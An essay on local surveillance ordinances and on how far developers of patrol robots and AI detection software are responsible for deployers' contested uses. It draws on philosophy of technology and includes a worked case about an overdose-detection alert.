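The AI Act defines a system's purpose largely by the developer's description, whereas under a growing number of American local laws, elected officials decide which purposes are acceptable. Seattle, Oakland and San Francisco are among the cities with such surveillance ordinances. Typically, a city department must publish a policy describing what a technology is for, who may use it and how long the department will keep the data. The city council then votes on the policy in public before the department acquires or uses the technology, and the department reports on its use each year.

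California's AB 481, passed in 2021, applies a similar process to police equipment that it defines as military. The definition includes drones and remotely piloted ground vehicles, so it covers a robot dog that an officer steers with a tablet. It less clearly covers a K5, which usually drives itself. The police must publish a proposed policy at least 30 days before a public hearing. The elected body may approve the policy only if it finds that no reasonable alternative would achieve the same safety and that the policy protects the public's civil rights. It must review the policy every year.

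AB 481 also requires police to get the elected body's approval before they use equipment they already own for a purpose it has not yet approved. Honolulu's police looked for new tasks for their idle robot dog, and under such a rule they would have had to return to the council before using it for them. Boston Dynamics' contracts do not give elected officials a vote on new uses.

The evidence on compliance is mixed and comes mostly from individual disputes. AB 481 required San Francisco's supervisors to vote in public on police robots carrying explosive charges, so residents could object before the supervisors reversed their approval. The approval process worked in that case, but the case doesn't show whether officers follow a policy once they have one.

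In 2020, San Francisco police obtained live access to a business district's private cameras during protests over the killing of George Floyd. Activists sued, arguing that the city's surveillance ordinance required the police to get the supervisors' approval. A trial judge ruled for the city in 2022 because the police had used the same cameras before the ordinance took effect, and the ordinance let them keep using existing technology for a time. In 2024 the city's voters loosened the ordinance, allowing police to use a new technology for up to a year before submitting a policy.

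Disclosure can also be too vague to be useful. New York's law requires the police to publish policies on surveillance technology but does not give the council a vote. In 2022, the police department's inspector general criticized the department for grouping different technologies together and describing them in general terms. Virginia officers gave "T" as a search reason, and a council that receives entries like that can't tell whether the police kept to the approved purpose. AB 481 sets no fine for breaking its rules.

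These laws also bind only public agencies. A landlord can rent a patrol robot, and a delivery company can film its drivers, without asking a city council. The San Francisco animal shelter needed a permit for the sidewalk, but no official had to approve the robot's purpose. California's consumer privacy law fills part of the gap. It covers workers at larger for-profit companies and requires that the use of their data be proportionate to the purpose it was collected for, but it generally exempts nonprofits, including animal shelters. A shelter in Paris that filmed people sleeping outside its fence would have to justify the recordings under the GDPR, which applies to both charities and companies.

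## Should developers limit what deployers do?

Many contested uses are legal, so each developer has to decide whether to allow them. Some developers say they have no such decision to make, because they only make a tool and whoever uses it is responsible for the results. Their argument depends on whether tools can carry values, which people have long disputed.

### Are tools neutral?

Few philosophers explicitly defend the view that technology is morally neutral, but Heyndels names Joseph Pitt as a clear exception. Miller sets out Pitt's argument in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* and then argues against it. Pitt claims that an artifact contains a value, in any interesting sense, only if people can find the value by examining the artifact, and that they can't. He asks readers to imagine the drawings for a highway overpass and to point to the value in them. An arrow marks the height of the arch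 and a number gives the depth of the roadbed, but both represent distances rather than values.

Pitt defines a value as a person's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates that person to act. Engineers make choices based on their values, but so does everyone who makes decisions, so he considers it trivial to say that engineers' products are full of values. He also worries that people blame machines to excuse whoever chose to use them. The drawings for a patrol robot would seem to support him, since they would show a camera, a loudspeaker and a top speed but nothing about homeless people.

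The political theorist Langdon Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, argues that a design can settle a public dispute without a vote. His best-known example is the roughly 200 low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, New York. Robert Moses, who ran much of the region's public building, supposedly kept them low so that buses could not bring poor and Black New Yorkers to the beach. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced the story to two interviews in a biography of Moses. American parkways generally excluded buses and trucks anyway, and people could reach the beaches by other routes, so the bridges are poor evidence for Winner's claim.

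One of Winner's better examples is Cyrus McCormick II, who installed molding machines in his Chicago factory in the mid-1880s at an estimated cost of $500,000. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, but they let him replace the skilled workers who had organized a union. He abandoned them after three years, when the union was gone. Pitt could accept all of this, because the purpose was McCormick's.

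The mechanical tomato harvester is harder for Pitt to explain. Researchers at the University of California developed it, and Winner knew of nobody who thought they had plotted against small farms. But each machine cost more than $50,000 and suited only large growers. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and an estimated 32,000 jobs had disappeared by the late 1970s. The machine's size and price explain these declines better than anyone's intentions.

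The philosopher Robert Rosenberger takes a position between the two in *Designs against the Homeless*. He borrows the term "multistability" from another philosopher, Don Ihde, for the idea that a technology can serve several uses, though its physical form limits which ones, and that one use usually dominates. People mostly sit on park benches, but some sleep on them. A divider across the seat prevents sleeping but still allows sitting. Hoods and locks on trash cans similarly stop people from collecting food and recyclable cans. In the 1990s, Amtrak rebuilt ledges and removed alcoves where homeless people had slept in New York's Penn Station, while officers issued more citations.

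A design can have this effect without anyone intending it. At Laurier station in Montreal, the designer Jean-Paul Pothier mounted single seats on the wall at two heights so that children could use the lower ones, but the arrangement also prevents anyone from lying down across the seats. Rosenberger also points out that a designer does not decide how many benches a factory makes or where a city installs them, so responsibility extends to the people who do.

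Miller proposes a test for when an artifact embodies a value. Its function must be value-laden, the function must require certain physical features, and those features must have no other reasonable justification. The last condition is hard to meet. For example, a bench divider may also help an older person stand up. Software that detects people lying on the ground may help find those who have collapsed, though that justification fails if the robot then orders them to leave.

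The neutrality claim is partly right despite these objections, because most tools allow many uses and their makers do not choose among them. But a tool can make some uses far easier. A guard could wake a row of sleepers every forty minutes, as the storage company's robot did in the earlier example, but the company would have to find a guard willing to do it and pay for two hours of work a night (12 rounds of ten minutes each over eight hours). The robot does the same rounds at almost no extra cost. An essay from IEET, a technology ethics institute, makes a similar point about guns, which may not kill people by themselves but make a particular kind of killing much more likely.

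Pitt is right that the company remains responsible for every warning, even if the developer is also responsible. Miller replies that neutrality can be an excuse too, since arms dealers use it to avoid answering for what their weapons do.

Miller also argues that expected misuse is a weaker reason not to build something than a bad value embodied in the thing itself, because expected good uses count in favor of building it. Patrol robots and license-plate readers have good uses, so a developer that wants to restrict them has to compare benefits and harms rather than simply condemn the machine.

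### Why a developer might share responsibility

One reason for developers to set limits is that they could have foreseen the harm. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), manufacturers' internal risk assessments routinely serve as evidence in American product liability cases of which hazards the manufacturers knew about or could have known about. "Could have known" also covers a developer that chose not to look for hazards.

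*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) warns that function creep makes foreseeability unstable for manufacturers. This is true of particular uses, but developers can still foresee misuse in general terms. The maker of a pothole detector may not guess that a city will want to find tents with it, but it can guess that some city will want to find something other than potholes. Such general foresight creates only a weak duty. A company that sells a million kitchen knives can be nearly certain that someone will use one to hurt another person, but few people think it should stop selling them. The duty becomes much stronger when the developer knows something about a particular buyer, or when the buyer asks for a feature that has few harmless uses.

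Another reason for developers to limit what deployers do is that some developers keep control of their systems. If a company that rents out its robots or hosts its own model learns of a serious harm that it could easily stop, doing nothing is hard to defend. However, if responsibility depends on continuing control, a developer could reduce its responsibility by giving up control, for instance by selling robots outright. It should answer for that decision too, since it had full control when it decided.

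Profit is a weaker reason to hold developers responsible for what deployers do. A grocer who sells lunch to police officers also profits from their work, and nobody holds the grocer responsible for an arrest. Profit matters more when the income comes from the contested use itself, as when a customer pays extra for software that finds people sleeping in cars. It also affects how far others should trust the developer's judgment. A company that rents 20 robots to one customer at $5,000 a month each earns $1.2 million a year, and has a strong motive to accept that customer's explanations.

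The most serious charge is complicity, which means knowingly contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. A man who lends a burglar a ladder, knowing what it is for, is complicit even though the burglar decides to use it. How badly he acted depends partly on how much he knew and how much the ladder helped. By the same reasoning, a developer that trains a detector to a customer's specifications is more deeply involved than one that sells a standard camera.

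But a developer can be complicit in a use only if that use was wrong, and the dispute over a contested use is usually about whether it was wrong. If a city was justified in clearing a sidewalk, the developer that helped was not complicit.

### How responsibility gets lost in a supply chain

Developers often depend on other companies' parts, so each company can say that another is responsible. Widder and Nafus found that engineers had a narrow sense of responsibility, which *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* links to building AI systems from modules. Each team can do careful work on its own module and ignore harm elsewhere in the chain.

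Suppose a city wants a list of vans that people live in. One company supplies the cameras, a second pays workers to draw boxes around vans, a third trains the detector, and a fourth combines everything and sends the vans' locations to the city. A towing firm then removes the vans, and a woman loses the one she slept in. The camera company can still truthfully say that it only records streets, the labeling company that it only draws boxes, and the towing firm that it only follows the city's list.

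*No One to Blame* (2026) lists nine categories of conditions under which nobody can hold anyone accountable for an AI system. These include gaps between organizations in a supply chain and the sharing of responsibility among too many people within one organization. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) praises European rules that trace an action from provider to deployer to overseer, and proposes tracing it further, to the people whose judgment a model reflects.

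Responsibility could extend as far as the workers who drew the boxes. Their share should be small because, although they knew the category was "lived-in vehicle", they probably had no say in what the city would do and could have lost their income by refusing. It makes more sense to give the duty to ask about the whole system to the company that combined the parts, because it sees both the detector and the list that reaches the city. The city is still mainly responsible, since it decided to tow.

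### A customer's record as a reason to refuse

In *No Justice, No Robots*, the robotics researchers Williams and Haring argue that roboticists should not work with American police at all. They also led a 2020 campaign whose signatories publicly refused such work.

They begin by arguing that anyone who builds a robot with a partner has to trust the partner to use it well, so a rational collaborator needs good evidence that the partner will. Their example is an invented roboticist named Rita. Her hospital delivery robot could in theory be used to push patients down the stairs, but she can dismiss that risk because nobody at the hospital is likely to want to do that. Misuse is harder to dismiss if she develops a bomb-disposal robot with a police lieutenant. Police in Dallas killed a gunman in 2016 with explosives carried by a robot, and police in Maine used a robot to blow up a man's home in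 2018.

Rita must also trust the lieutenant's colleagues, other departments that might acquire the robot, and policing as an institution. Robots do change hands; by 2016, the Pentagon had transferred about 700 to police through its surplus program. Williams and Haring's case against the institution includes the origins of some police forces in slave patrols, racial disparities in drug enforcement, and poor accountability. They cite an analysis that found only 5% of civilian complaints against the Los Angeles police ended in the civilian's favor.

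In their view, even a bomb robot that never hurts anyone would be unjustified. Working on it would lend the police scientific credibility, help increase their budgets, and discourage students from communities that police have mistreated from entering robotics. They want other institutions, such as social services, to take over the useful work that now requires police.

The comparison between the hospital and the police is convincing, because the risk from a machine depends heavily on who has it. It is less obvious how much a bad record should count. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 departments that buy a robot will misuse it within a year, and that a check of past conduct flags 60% of those departments and 10% of the rest. The check would flag 110 departments, and 12 of them, or 11%, would misuse the robot, compared with 2% of all buyers. That higher risk is a good reason to ask flagged departments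 more questions and give them stricter terms. But since most of them would not misuse the robot, the risk justifies refusing them only if the likely misuse is grave.

The case for refusing completely depends more on the argument about credibility, which is difficult to measure. A university that helps design a police robot probably gives the police more credibility than a company known for selling to almost anyone. The harm from refusing to provide a bomb robot is easier to see, because someone may have to approach the bomb in person. A city with no alternative institution yet can't wait for one to develop.

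Williams and Haring also suggest that when a department has published little about its conduct, researchers may treat the lack of data as evidence against it. That makes it hard for a good department with poor records to prove itself. A developer could instead make the data a condition of the sale. Williams and Haring's list of questions for researchers who propose police projects would be a useful start. It includes requests for evidence of violence or racism in the department over the past ten years, and for proof that people in the affected community approved the technology and helped design it.

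### Authority over police and employers

Developers are not elected, so critics can fairly ask why a company should decide how the police work. The Pentagon made this objection to Anthropic, and Flock gives a similar reason for leaving decisions to local governments.

A company that refuses to sell to a police department, however, has no more authority over it than the department would have over the company by refusing to buy. Switching off a system that officers already depend on is much closer to governing them. The objection is therefore strong against a dominant supplier that changes its terms during a contract, or blocks a use that an elected council has openly debated and approved. It is weaker, as with Flock's shared network, when the council has false information or the affected people can't vote for its members.

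The objection hardly applies to employers, because workers don't elect their managers. Winner observes that Americans have long accepted that "democracy stops at the factory gates". An employer may still resent a developer's interference, but that is a commercial dispute, and the employer can negotiate or choose another supplier.

Developers also influence policy when they impose no rules. Winner argues that people have the most freedom to shape a technology when they first introduce it, and that equipment, investment and habit then make their choices hard to reverse. A developer that gives police one button to search every participating city's cameras has already affected how they investigate. Williams and Haring add that researchers can refuse harmful work immediately, whereas regulators are often slow to act until something has gone badly wrong. This argument supports refusing a use until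 an elected body has considered it, but gives less support for overruling that body afterward.

### What a developer can know

A developer rarely sees how a customer's guards treat people. If it tries to judge every complaint, it will make mistakes, and some will hurt customers who did nothing wrong. This objection to limiting deployers holds when the product is general-purpose, the order looks routine and the customer hides its purpose.

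A developer cannot claim to be ignorant of a customer's purpose when the customer has stated it, as San José did when it asked for software to find lived-in vehicles. If the developer knows too little to judge a request, it can ask the customer for more information.

The deployer may also know too little. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives three reasons why an organization using AI may be unaware of its risks: suppliers may keep what they know confidential, they may not know that they have created a risk, or the risk may appear only when several companies' technologies interact. A developer can also notice patterns that no single customer sees. If each of 50 cities gets two complaints a year about a robot's recorded warnings, no city has much reason to worry. A developer that collected all 100 might find that most came from people the warnings had woken. It should at least share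 that finding with its customers, even if it lets each of them decide what to do.

### When another company will make the sale

Refusing a customer can reduce a contested use, even though the customer can often buy from a competitor. If the customer does, the refusal costs the developer money and may help nobody. To estimate the average effect, suppose a refused city has an 80% chance of finding an equivalent product after three months and a 20% chance of giving up. Over a two-year contract, refusal would prevent an average of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 24 = 7.2 months of the contested use, or 30% of it.

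Williams and Haring reply that robots are special-purpose machines, so police need roboticists to deliberately build features such as firing a taser or matching faces against a database of suspects. They make an exception for cheap, general-purpose drones. Their reply is right about unusual features, which may take specialists months to develop, but it is weaker for finished products. Police can now buy a ready-to-use robot dog, and a customer may be able to adapt a general AI model with a written instruction.

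A developer that knows it is helping with something wrong isn't excused because another company would have done the same work. A getaway driver can't defend himself by saying the gang had another driver. If five companies would each prefer to refuse a job but each accepts because it assumes another will, the customer gets the product from a company that didn't want to sell it. A public agreement among the five to refuse could prevent this, provided no other company offers the same product.

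The objection is most persuasive when the developer would sell with better protections than its competitors. A company that keeps reliable logs and limits how long customers store data may do more good by staying in the market than by leaving it to a company that does neither. But any developer can tell itself this, so it should be able to name the protection its competitor lacks.

### Vague rules and people who want protection

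A rule against "intimidation" gives a developer a lot of discretion. The developer could punish a small charity for a robot patrol after a bad headline and overlook the same patrol by a police department that rents 20 robots. The objection to selective enforcement is valid whenever a rule is vague enough to allow either result. Letting customers appeal would help, and so would publishing decisions, because outsiders could then compare how the developer treated similar cases.

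More precise rules would also help, but they are easier to get around. If a contract forbids playing recorded warnings to people lying on public sidewalks between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., both parties can tell whether the customer has broken the rule. But the customer could still park the robot beside the sleepers with its lights flashing. Rosenberger describes property owners and cities using sprinklers, loud music and irritating noise to keep people from sleeping in a place, and no list of bans could cover every method. A developer could combine specific bans with a general rule against driving people away, and enforce the general rule only after a written warning that describes the conduct.

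Restrictions can also take protection from people who want it. Someone sleeping in a tent can be robbed or assaulted, and may want a camera nearby. Williams and Haring's evidence against the Los Angeles police includes both inattention to crimes against people of color and excessive enforcement of minor offenses. A community can suffer from both, and refusing to supply the police addresses only the excessive enforcement.

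This objection holds when the people burdened by a system also want its benefits, but not when a customer claims to protect people it has never asked, or protects one group by moving another. The San Francisco animal shelter's employees wanted to feel safe, but that was not evidence that the people in the tents wanted the robot. The obvious solution is to ask the people affected, though they may disagree with each other. A developer should be suspicious if a customer consulted only shop owners about a patrol that passes where people sleep.

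### An alert for people lying on the ground

These arguments suggest that a developer's duty to prevent a harm grows with how clearly it can foresee the harm, how bad the harm would be, and how much control it has. A small duty might require only asking the buyer a few questions before a sale, while a larger one could require contract terms, a technical restriction or refusing to sell.

Suppose a downtown business association rents four patrol robots and asks the developer to add an alert that notifies its guards whenever a robot detects someone lying on the ground between midnight and six in the morning. Three people died of overdoses in local doorways last winter, and the guards carry naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses. The association has also lobbied the city for two years to clear those doorways, and its guards once threw away people's blankets.

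The developer can easily foresee that guards will use the alert to move people on. It also has a lot of control, because it owns the robots and the alerts pass through its servers. Losing a sheltered place to sleep in winter is a serious harm. Under a simple version of the graded duty, the developer should therefore refuse. But an overdose can kill someone within minutes, so the developer also has to count the serious harm that refusing could do.

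Suppose the robots send 300 alerts a month, two of them for overdoses. Waking everyone would disturb 298 people who had not overdosed, but most of them could keep sleeping if guards checked their breathing from a few feet away and left those who were breathing normally. The developer should therefore supply the alert only on terms that keep it close to its medical purpose. Under those terms, the robot would play no message telling people to leave, and the system would delete each location after a day. Guards would record whether they left the person alone, gave medical help or told the person to move. Each month the association would give the totals to the developer and to a local outreach group, which would ask people sleeping in the area whether the figures matched their experience.

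The outreach group should also speak to them before the trial starts. Some might welcome the alert, since they are the most likely to need naloxone, but others might prefer to sleep where no robot can see them. If nearly everyone objected, the association would need a much better case that the alert was for their benefit.

These terms would put very little burden on an association that wants to prevent deaths. If the association rejected them, the developer should decline to supply the alert, even if a competitor might then supply it without conditions. If the association accepted them and the reports later showed guards telling 200 of 300 people to move, the developer should switch off the alert. It could leave the rest of the patrol running, so the association would keep the protection it had before.

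Small changes to the request would call for different responses.

| Change to the request | Why it matters | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital wants the alert in its own parking garage, with nurses responding | Medical help is the likely result, and nurses have little reason to clear the area | Supply it on ordinary terms |
| The association wants the robot to order people to leave | Someone who has overdosed can't obey, so the order does not serve the medical purpose | Refuse to add the order |
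| The association wants to buy the software and run it offline | The developer could not check the reports against its own records or switch off the alert | Refuse the offline sale and offer to rent the system |

The offline sale exposes a problem with the graded duty. If the duty shrank with the developer's control, the developer would owe the people in the doorways less after selling the software, when it could no longer help them. The developer should instead judge its duty by the control it has before the sale, when it can still refuse to sell.
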